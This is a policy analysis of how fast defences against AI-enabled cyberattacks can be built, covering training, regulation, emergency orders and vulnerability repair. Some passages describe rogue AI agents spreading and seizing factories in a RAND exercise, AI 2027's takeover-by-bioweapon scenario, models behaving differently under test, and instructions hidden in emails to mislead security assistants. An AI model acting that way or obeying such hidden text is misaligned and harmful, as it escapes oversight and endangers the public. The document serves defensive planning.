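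A better course can shorten the training lag. Duke Energy, which runs six US nuclear stations, replaced operator courses of 15 to 24 months with a standard 12-month course for 12 people, according to NEI's *Innovative Approach to the Nuclear Initial License Operator Training*. NEI is the industry's trade body and has an interest in presenting this as a success. Even if its account is accurate, the new course is twice as long as a six-month warning window.

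### Faster ways to add capable people

Cross-training takes people who already have most of a skill and teaches them the rest. A company's network administrator knows its systems and has already been vetted, so they may need weeks of training where an outsider needs months. In the ISACA survey, 46% of respondents said more than half of their security staff had come from other fields. Yet the share of enterprises training non-security staff for security roles fell from 41% to 29% in a year.

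How much time cross-training saves depends on which prior experience the licensing body accepts. A former Navy reactor operator can skip the civilian experience requirement but must still complete the course at the new plant. Security clearances transfer more easily. Someone who has one can move to another part of the US Department of War in about two days, so an agency can build an emergency team from cleared staff long before it could clear new recruits.

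Retired staff bring experience at once, but some of it is out of date. NRC rules require working reactor operators to requalify every 24 months and pass an operating test every year, so a retired operator can't simply return to the control room. Retirees could still teach, which would relieve the main shortage. If they did all the teaching in the example above, the ten analysts and ten trainees would do the work of 12 analysts instead of 9.

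Narrowing the task saves the most training time. An EMT course takes 120 to 150 hours, while a paramedic course takes 1,200 to 1,800. After a disaster, newly trained EMTs could give oxygen and CPR while paramedics handled drugs and heart monitoring. British supermarkets did something similar when they pulled network cables out of refrigeration controllers. Anyone can learn to unplug a cable in a minute if an expert has already worked out which cable to unplug and how that will affect the food.

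Drills are cheap, and a team can hold one in an afternoon. They let people who are already competent practise a plan together and find out who has no authority to act or which phone numbers are wrong, but they don't teach new skills.

### What RAND's exercise found

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, which began in spring 2025. Each lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Players took the roles of senior US officials advising the president. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the officials learned that AI agents were acting on their own, had spread through computer networks worldwide and were taking over factories.

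The players' choices depended on who had attacked. They wanted to deter a move against Taiwan if it was China, but would need China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they saw no way to do both. They therefore wanted analysts who could identify the attacker quickly. Many noted that most people with the right knowledge of AI work for private companies, so the government might have to borrow them. Agreements to do that could be ready far sooner than the government could train its own team. Even with the right people, speed would still be a problem. OpenAI needed about a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

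Many players thought existing capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread widely. They stressed building capability and resilience before a crisis, and asked for a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first, arrangements with the companies that run it, secure communications, backup systems and a detailed response plan. An official could start on the list and the plan tomorrow. Manual backups take longer because a water company, for example, has to train operators to run its plant by hand and keep them in practice.

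The exercise is decent evidence of what informed people find missing when they face such a crisis, but it cannot show that the things they asked for would work. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the scenario set how far the AI had spread. RAND plans further runs in which players may already have some of these capabilities, which would be a better test.

A second RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, covers situations in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI developers write rules for raising the alarm and test them in regular training exercises. Staff can't rehearse a response well if nobody has decided what should start it. They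 also warn that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, so a team trained only in ordinary security would not be fully prepared.

### Whether AI assistants can replace experience

If an AI assistant let beginners work as well as experienced staff, much of the training lag would disappear. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from security operations centres, where analysts decide which alerts are real attacks.

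*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps analysts sort suspicious emails reported by users. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious, though an attacker would want the agent to call a malicious email harmless. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and sorting emails is one of the most repetitive tasks in security.

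The user study in *ContextBuddy* (2025) is more relevant here because it included non-experts. Its assistant suggests which background information to check when investigating an alert. With its help, participants classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time. A gain of that size could make a trainee useful sooner, but it doesn't show that trainees caught up with experienced analysts.

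*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent working alone. The agent caught 461 of 475 real attacks (97.1%) and correctly dismissed 73.4% of harmless alerts. The paper reports that experienced analysts typically catch 85–90% and dismiss 70–80%, but those figures come from operational data, so the analysts and the agent did not face the same alerts.

Suppose a centre receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. Given its error rates, the agent would pass on nearly all of the 10, along with about 264 harmless ones, so only about one in 28 flagged alerts would be real. A company that let the agent disconnect every flagged machine would suffer hundreds of needless interruptions a day. The agent would remove almost three-quarters of the sorting, but someone with judgement would still have to deal with the rest.

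Some of that judgement depends on local knowledge. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes about fourteen months in a university's security centre, where 10 to 20 student analysts worked with two full-time analysts and two managers. The researchers watched the work, built an AI companion around it and studied how analysts used it on real cases. The students needed to know the university's systems, its users and the alerts that kept recurring, and a newly installed assistant would not know these either. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much the companion helped, but it suggests that a centre wanting a tailored assistant should start building it well before a crisis.

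AI might also speed up learning. *EduSOC* (2026) presents a simulated security centre in which students investigate incidents with AI characters as colleagues. Students' gains in knowledge were inconsistent, and postgraduates in information security, who presumably already knew the most, gained the most.

These studies all concern computer security, and none shows a beginner with an assistant matching an experienced responder during a live attack. They also do not show whether an assistant could help a beginner treat a patient or work on a live power line, where much of the training is physical practice.

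### Relying on AI staff when AI is the threat

Replacing people with AI assistants is riskier when the attacker is also an AI system. An assistant built on the same model as the attacker could share its weaknesses, and if the model is untrustworthy, the assistant may be too. Attackers can also hide instructions in emails and files that the assistant reads. Somani and colleagues note that models may behave differently in tests, so testing beforehand gives limited reassurance. If the developer withdrew the model in an emergency, a security centre that had stopped hiring beginners might have too few people who could work without it.

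Some players in every run of RAND's exercise argued instead that attacks by AI would probably require AI defences. The PaperCut campaign supports their view, because when AI agents can take over a network within minutes, an analyst who has to wake a manager will often be too late.

A simpler tool than an AI assistant may be fast enough, though. A fixed rule can cut off a print server as soon as it starts running commands that print servers never need, and it contains no AI model that could be deceived or withdrawn. Such rules miss attacks that nobody anticipated. An older, weaker AI model could look for those, provided it can only advise staff and cannot change systems itself. Neither option performs as well as the best assistant does when it is working well, and both still need people who can take over. A centre can check whether its staff can do so by running an occasional shift with the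 assistant switched off.

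## Legislation, rulemaking and emergency orders

A government can require organisations to run drills, patch faster or disconnect old equipment, but the requirement protects no one until they comply. The lead time of a legal measure consists of the time lawmakers and officials take to make the rule, the grace period they usually allow before it binds anyone, and the time the organisations it covers need to comply. They can do some or all of that work during the grace period.

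If organisations start work as soon as the final text appears,

lead time = time to make the rule + the longer of the grace period and the work

Suppose officials take 30 months to make a rule and allow 12 months' grace, and the work takes 18 months. If organisations start when the rule is made, the lead time is 48 months with or without the grace period. In practice, many don't start until the deadline is close, so a shorter grace period can still save time.

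### The ordinary route in the United States

Congress often sets a goal in a statute and leaves an agency to write the detailed rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, considers them and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important rules before publication, normally for up to 90 days. A final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 if its economic effects are large. Opponents can ask a court to suspend or cancel it. In August 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down the Federal Trade Commission's ban on most contracts that stop workers from joining a competitor, 19 months after the agency proposed the ban and 15 days before it would have taken effect.

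The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act has taken much longer. It will require organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, health and transport, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and to report ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

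| Step | Date | Months after the law |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden signs the law | 15 March 2022 | 0 |
| CISA publishes its proposal | 4 April 2024 | 25 |
| Comments close, after a one-month extension | 3 July 2024 | 28 |
| Legal deadline for the final rule | 4 October 2025 | 43 |
| First revised target | May 2026 | 50 |
| Second revised target | September 2026 | 54 |
| CISA sends the final rule to OIRA | 1 October 2026 | 55 |

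CISA delayed its cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure to May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* gives the dates of the proposal, the comment period and the legal deadline.

CISA published its proposal almost on time, and nearly all the delay came afterwards. Companies objected that the proposal covered too many of them, overlapped with other reporting rules, and defined incidents so broadly that minor reports would overwhelm CISA, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA planned extra public meetings for March and April 2026 but had to postpone them until June because its parent department's funding lapsed, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to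 finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

OIRA was still reviewing the CIRCIA final rule on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. If OIRA uses its full 90 days and CISA then allows 60 days before the rule takes effect, the reporting duties would begin around the start of March, almost five years after CIRCIA became law.

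The rule would mainly help CISA learn of attacks sooner, which could lengthen the warning window, but it would not fix any flaws. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is also long compared with recent attacks. Under such a rule, the first victim of the PaperCut campaign could have met the deadline and still reported after the main wave was over.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and other EU deadlines

In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend and adopt it. If the law is a regulation, it then applies directly in every member state, often in phases. One such regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of products that contain software, from phone apps to industrial controllers.

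| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Making the law, from proposal to entry into force | 15 September 2022 to 10 December 2024 | 27 months |
| Grace period for reporting duties | To 11 September 2026 | 21 months |
| Grace period for the remaining duties | To 11 December 2027 | 36 months |

The reporting duties began four years after the proposal, and the remaining duties will begin a little more than five years after it. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must now give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. From December 2027, manufacturers must also design products securely and provide security updates, usually for at least five years.

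The reporting duties cover products already on the market, but most of the other duties apply to a product that went on sale before 11 December 2027 only if its maker substantially modifies it. Old devices will therefore remain in use long after the law fully applies. If owners replace refrigeration controllers every twenty years at a steady rate, only 15% of installed controllers would be new enough for the design rules to cover by December 2030, and 50% by December 2037.

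The trigger also limits what the reporting duties can achieve. Sistany argues that a manufacturer can find a serious flaw, record it and ship the product anyway, with no duty to report the flaw until somebody exploits it. Regulators use this trigger because outsiders can observe an attack but can't easily observe what a company knows. A duty to report every flaw might also discourage companies from looking for flaws. Sistany concedes that the threat of a 24-hour deadline gives manufacturers some reason to fix flaws before attackers find them, but doubts that it increases the number of engineers available to do so.

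The EU can also postpone its deadlines. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and was due to impose its main duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The duties for systems such as applicant screening tools now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into products such as machinery begin in August 2028 instead of August 2027.

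There is a good argument for the delay, because companies that must comply without standards may spend money on the wrong controls. But defence planners cannot treat the date in a statute as fixed. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 gained little from being early, so they may be less willing to prepare for the next deadline. The postponement went from proposal to law in eight months, so the EU can legislate fairly quickly when it has a firm date to meet, at least if the change gives companies more time.

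### CISA's directive of 10 June 2026

A government can move faster when existing law allows an official to give orders. US law lets the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Eight days after he signed it, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaced its previous patching deadlines. CISA did not have to publish a proposal for public comment first, although it had consulted agencies and industry.

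According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), four factors determine how urgent a fix is:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
- whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack
- whether a successful attacker gains total or only partial control

These factors can combine in 16 ways, which InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* lists with their deadlines. The deadlines follow a fairly simple pattern:

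| Factors present | Deadline in calendar days |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| One | 14 days if the flaw is in the catalogue, 60 if the system is exposed or the attack is automatable |
| Only total control, or none | The system's next major upgrade |

If a catalogued flaw gives an attacker total control and at least one other factor is present, the agency must also check whether attackers got in before the fix. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that only 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system update, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

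An agency can extend its deadline by reducing its exposure. It has 14 days to fix a flaw that gives total control of a public web server but is not in the catalogue and is hard to exploit automatically. If the agency takes the server off the internet, total control is the only factor left and the fix can wait for the next major upgrade. If CISA then adds the flaw to the catalogue, the deadline becomes 14 days again.

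The three-day limit can be less strict than it sounds, because it starts only when CISA lists the flaw or the agency's own scans record it, whichever comes first. PHP's developers released their patch on 21 October 2026. CISA urged everyone to install it that day but did not add the flaws to its catalogue until 26 October, with a deadline of 29 October, as MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports. An agency that relied on the catalogue date could have waited eight days after the patch, while the attackers that Dream traced began on the third day. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, adds that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch.

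The work also fills most of the three days. CISA's guidance, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, gives agencies two hours to find out whether a newly listed flaw needs the full response. They should collect evidence from computers' memory, which is lost at shutdown, and then install critical patches within the first 24 hours. They should study the evidence on the second day and report by the end of the third.

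CISA gave agencies 60 days to revise their procedures and 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines and identify every system that outsiders can reach. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reports that officials discussed a three-day limit in May, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The government took about two months to decide and gave agencies six more to prepare. By December, anyone could already download GLM-5.3, which was similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks. However, CISA applied the three-day limit to PHP before the grace period ended, so agencies got some benefit earlier.

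### Whether agencies comply

The grace period for Directive 26-04 runs to 7 December 2026, so there are no useful compliance figures for it. The nearest evidence comes from Directive 25-01, which CISA issued in December 2024. It required agencies to apply a set of secure settings to their cloud services, such as a second proof of identity at login. In Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, and ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* (2026), the results of an official audit look poor:

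| Requirement | Deadline | Agencies that missed it, out of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of cloud accounts | February 2025 | 40 |
| Assessment tools in place | April 2025 | 53 |
| All mandatory settings | June 2025 | 88 |
| All mandatory settings, checked again | February 2026 | 78 |

Only ten more agencies complied in the eight months after the final deadline. At that pace the other 78 would need more than five years. The audit counted an agency as failing if it lacked even one mandatory setting, so the share of settings in place was probably much higher than the share of agencies that complied. But 40 agencies failed to finish their list of cloud accounts on time, and that task was only an inventory.

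Federal law requires agencies to obey these directives, but the auditors found that CISA has no power to enforce them. Under its earlier directive on known exploited flaws, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. To help with the cloud settings, CISA had also run more than 80 information sessions and given 17 organisations hands-on support.

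Directive 26-04 may do better because a previous directive required agencies to report vulnerabilities automatically to a central dashboard, which lets CISA see more of what they are doing. Sistany argues that this reporting makes the new deadlines enforceable. Given the audit, a safer claim is that CISA will know who has missed a deadline, but a senior official elsewhere in government would still have to decide what to do about it.

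Staff also have to find the affected equipment. The White House budget office told agencies to finish inventories of connected devices, including operational technology, by September 2024. Two years later, 7 of the 22 agencies that GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) reviewed had met all of the budget office's requirements. The other 15 would struggle to carry out an order to disconnect every vulnerable controller within a day if they don't know where their controllers are.

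### Emergency powers in other fields

Officials in several fields have issued emergency orders within three weeks of an event or request.

| Order | Clock starts | Order issued after | Who could or had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's order to disconnect SolarWinds products, 2020 | The break-in becomes public | Less than a day | Federal civilian agencies |
| First pipeline security directive, 2021 | Ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline | About 3 weeks | About 100 pipeline operators |
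| Authorisation of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, 2020 | The companies apply | 3 weeks | The companies and vaccination sites |
| Permission to exceed pollution limits in Texas, 2021 | The grid operator asks | Less than a day | Power plants in most of Texas |

Making an emergency order permanent takes much longer. After the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used a law that lets it skip public comment when security requires immediate action. Its first directive made operators report incidents and appoint a cybersecurity coordinator. A second, in July, required specific protective measures. TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack, and had not finished it a year later. Meanwhile, it renewed the temporary directives each year.

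The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical product during a declared emergency if the product may be effective, its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. Its advisers and staff reviewed the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in three weeks, compared with a usual target of six to ten months or more for full approval. That speed depended on the companies having already run a trial with about 44,000 volunteers, which began in July 2020. The emergency power shortened the review, and funding and early production shortened the rest of the process.

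The Texas order is the clearest example of legal permission not being enough. During the February 2021 freeze, the Department of Energy let power plants exceed pollution limits, but many could not run because their equipment had frozen or they had no gas. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power.

The EU can also move fast, because Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets governments adopt certain emergency measures without the Parliament's approval. In July 2022, as Russian gas supplies fell, the Commission proposed that countries cut their gas use by 15%, and the Council adopted the regulation 16 days later. The cuts were voluntary unless the Council declared an alert, and countries could begin immediately by telling people to use less.

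### What an order can reach

All these orders told existing organisations to use means they already had, or gave them permission to do so. An official can order a shutdown, a patch, a report, a change of priorities or the release of stock, and work can begin that day, but no order can immediately supply a transformer that hasn't been built or an operator who hasn't been trained. Directive 26-04 gives agencies three days to apply some patches but cannot give them more staff, and many had recently lost people to budget cuts. Butera said agencies should still be able to meet the limit and that CISA had rejected a 24-hour one for that reason.

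CISA's directives do not bind private companies, local governments or the military systems that Congress excluded, and they affect contractors only if agencies change their contracts. They therefore do not cover a typical US water company. In July 2026 attackers disrupted the water sector by changing the passwords on controllers, according to GAO. Even for federal buildings, no directive sets minimum security practices for operational technology, although agencies depend on it in more than 8,000 facilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*.

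Governments can sometimes extend an order to suppliers through their purchasing. The programme that approves cloud services for federal use told providers to adopt new rules for finding and reporting vulnerabilities by 7 December 2026, the day agencies' grace period ends. Providers can make the same improvements for their other customers. Browser makers can influence more websites than any of these officials, but only on security settings that a browser can check.

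### Error, abuse and lawsuits

Skipping consultation makes mistakes more likely. Pipeline operators complained that TSA's second directive set out detailed measures that suited office computers better than control systems, and in 2022 TSA rewrote it to set goals and let operators choose their methods. In March 2020 the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients, then withdrew the authorisation eleven weeks later because the drug was unlikely to work. Emergency procedures can also cause delay. When the US health secretary declared an emergency for COVID-19 tests in February 2020, laboratories that had generally been free to use their own tests needed FDA permission. The FDA relaxed this requirement on 29 February, after 25 days, which is longer than a three-week warning window.

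Tight patching deadlines can cause errors too. Smith cites a former CISA official, Tod Beardsley, who warned that they can overwhelm staff and make it harder to prioritize the most important work. Microsoft was reporting more than 1,000 vulnerabilities a month in late 2026, and Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) advises owners to test patches on less critical systems before installing them widely. It describes a November outage of Microsoft 365 that affected about 80% of customers. A fault in a July update caused the outage, but the fault appeared only under heavy load, so a quick test might not have caught it.

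The best argument for issuing a temporary order without consultation is that officials can correct it later, while attackers do not wait for a consultation to end. Directive 26-04 also limits the damage from mistakes by reserving three-day deadlines for a small share of flaws, and agencies that have severe difficulty installing a patch can ask CISA for help. Correction is harder when an order's effects are irreversible. If an official orders a factory to shut down a furnace, for example, cancelling the order the next day may not undo the damage.

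Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency, or be used for some other purpose. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Department of Energy used the same law as in Texas to order it to stay open. The department said the region risked power shortages. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups said there was no emergency and challenged the order. Such orders last up to 90 days, but the department renewed this one in August and November. The plant's owner put the net cost at $80 million by the end of September. An expiry date is a weak safeguard if the official who issued the order can keep renewing it. Requiring a court or legislature to approve each renewal would be a stronger one, and would not delay the original order.

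Courts can also stop an order before it achieves much. In November 2021 the US workplace safety agency required large employers to have staff vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The rule would have covered about 84 million workers, but the Supreme Court blocked it ten weeks later, finding that the agency had probably exceeded its powers. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to states' regular inspections of water systems by reinterpreting existing rules. Three states and two industry groups sued, an appeals court suspended the policy in July, and the agency withdrew it in October.

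Orders like CISA's face less risk from lawsuits because federal agencies rarely sue other parts of the government. The risk rises when officials use an old or vague law to control private organisations. A government that wants to order water companies to disconnect their controllers in a crisis therefore needs clear legal authority before the crisis starts.

In December 2015 Congress authorised the Department of Energy to issue emergency orders to grid operators, without notice if necessary, once the president declares a grid security emergency. A cyberattack can qualify, and each order lasts up to 15 days unless the department extends it. Officials could use this power within hours, but the department did not publish the procedures for issuing orders until January 2018, just over two years after the power became law.

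## Whether AI can shorten the slow steps

An AI assistant could probably have drafted the Department of Energy's emergency procedures in an afternoon. Lawyers, grid operators and officials would still have needed time to read the draft, object to parts of it and agree on a final text. The time AI can save on a defence depends on how much of the lead time is spent on work like drafting.

### Buterin's case that defenders speed up too

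Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the most forceful case for the optimistic view in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the worst ending of the AI 2027 scenario, an AI system covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged, even though it also implies a cure for cancer by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

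He estimates that for airborne diseases, cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a mild boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Combined, these measures would cut transmission by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the measures would bring that number down to one or fewer. He adds that the defences don't have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI system that already has a lot to lose.

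Buterin similarly expects developers to use AI to find nearly all the serious flaws in important programs before release. He accepts, however, that an attacker with sole access to a superhuman AI for finding flaws would have the advantage for a while.

He also says his argument gets stronger the longer AI takes to become dangerous, and he expects that to take longer than it does in the scenario. He agrees that many of his measures would be unrealistic in today's world on a short timeline, and that defence fails if one developer gets very far ahead of the rest.

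This argument works well as a reply to *AI 2027*, because *AI 2027* assumes that AI makes construction much faster. It is weaker against a takeoff that lasts three months inside one company, before AI has changed any factories. Defenders also face obstacles that a hostile AI system would not. They need the agreement of the people who run schools to fit air filters in every school, whereas the AI would not ask permission to build on a field.

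### The steps that AI leaves unchanged

Suppose AI makes a share p of a project's time s times faster and leaves the rest alone. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after an engineer who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

A 36-month project with nine months of design and paperwork has a p of 0.25. If AI does that work ten times faster, the nine months become 0.9 and the project takes 27.9 months, a speed-up of 1.29. If AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 27 months.

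| Share of the work that AI does ten times faster | Length of the project |
|---|---|
| 25% | 27.9 months |
| 50% | 19.8 months |
| 75% | 11.7 months |
| 93% | 5.9 months |
| 100% | 3.6 months |

To fit the project into a six-month window, AI would have to speed up about 93% of it tenfold. Even if AI made every step ten times faster, the project would still take more than three weeks.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. Some steps overlapped in the substation example, but design was part of the longest sequence, so doing the 6 months of design work ten times faster would save 5.4 of the 46 months.

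It also assumes that the steps stay the same. The best argument for optimism is that AI might find a way to avoid a slow step altogether, such as a cheap device that protects an old controller so that nobody has to replace it. This could save far more time than anything in the table, but engineers would have to find and build a separate workaround for each measure.

### How long vendors take to repair software

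AI should shorten repair times most in software, because programmers need no factory or building permit and computers can run many of the tests. Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI agents had found, confirmed and fixed flaws in real software without human help by October 2025. A year later OpenAI's Defense Factory, which repairs software for selected partners, was undoing only 0.53% of its fixes.

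New records in the public register of flaws rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The share of records rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Few records name the tool that found the flaw, so nobody can say how much of the increase is due to AI.

Vendors' repair times have hardly changed. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports of security flaws to vendors, gives each vendor 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest six weeks was 148 days, the highest in the series, but it is based on only 28 fixed cases. All these medians exclude flaws that vendors never fixed.

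The median has stayed just under the 120-day limit, which suggests that many vendors plan their work around the deadline. A vendor that could finish in ten days may still wait for its next scheduled release, so the steady median is weaker evidence than it seems that AI can't shorten this step.

Chrome's record supports that reading. Google took a median of 50 days to fix Chrome flaws reported by outsiders between 2020 and 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the fix took 16 to 26 days. AI reports may come with better evidence, or Google may give them priority, but these figures can't show which explanation is right. Even a 16-day fix would use up most of a three-week window before any user received the update.

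### Reports that maintainers never get to

Many widely used programs depend on open-source code, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports led to a fix under different programmes.

| Programme | How it sends reports | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected | 87 | 94% |
| Google's Project Zero, 2019–2021, before AI finders | Selected | 376 | 93% |
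| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Selected | 62 | 58% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, an AI agent | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws (12%), according to its own dashboard.

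Low shares like these are not new. An older automated tool that reports faults in Linux had 26% of its reports fixed within 90 days between 2019 and 2023. Many of the recent reports are only weeks old, and the programmes differ in how serious and reliable their findings are. So although the table shows that thousands of known flaws remain unresolved, it does not prove that sending reports in bulk causes maintainers to ignore them.

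A vendor that searches its own code can do much better. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). One release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla had connected the AI to its existing systems for removing duplicate reports, assigning work, checking patches and preparing releases.

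Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a repair into stages:

cost per accepted fix = (finding + checking) / share of reports that are genuine + preparing the fix + review and release

Suppose an AI system produces reports for $20 each, a person paid $100 an hour spends an hour checking each one, and half of them are genuine. Each fix takes four hours to prepare and five to review and release, at the same hourly rate. Each genuine report then costs $240 to find and check, $400 to fix, and $500 to review and release, for a total of $1,140. Making the reports free would save $40, and preparing fixes ten times faster would save $360. The $500 for review and release would remain, and the maintainer, not the company that sent the report, has to do that work.

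### What happened at the Project Glasswing companies

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview, allows a better test than a before-and-after count. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 partner organisations that had the model, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, with 267 Chinese companies that could not get it. It measures how much more the partners' disclosures grew than the Chinese companies' from October 2025 to September 2026. The partners were not a random sample, but the two groups had followed similar trends in the months before the launch, which makes the comparison more credible.

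The partners' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies, or roughly 36 extra flaws per organisation per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large companies outside China, ending that comparison in May because some of those companies may have gained access in June. That comparison showed a rise of only about 40%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison group.

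Mosk then asked whether the extra findings had slowed repairs, using 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to 116 vendors. The best estimate is that the partners became about 28% faster than other vendors outside China. The margin of error runs from 54% faster to 13% slower, so the data are consistent with a large improvement, no change or a small delay. Linux distributions, which package Linux software for users, did not have the model, but their median time to ship a fix for the partners' flaws stayed at one day.

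These results cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and made public. Most of the 10,000 or more serious flaws that Anthropic's partners had found within about a month were still undisclosed. The increase Mosk measured amounts to about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 organisations. At that rate, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months, although some of those flaws belong to other organisations that also had access. There may already be too little capacity to repair flaws that are not yet public.

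The scheme also shifted work to other vendors. Outside researchers who had studied only the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' products. Those vendors had to handle the extra reports without Mythos Preview.

The benefit against attackers is harder to judge. The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, but largely because the total number of flaws grew. The number exploited did not change.

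### When findings outgrow repairs

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models repair work as a queue. In simplified form, let a be the number of findings that need a repair each month, k the factor by which AI multiplies them, and μ the number that staff can repair. The backlog grows whenever

k × a > μ

so the largest increase that the team can absorb is k = μ/a. Suppose a company has 40 such findings a month and can repair 60. It can cope with a 1.5-fold increase. If AI doubles the findings to 80, the backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 120 after six months. If AI also raises repair capacity by half, to 90, the company keeps up.

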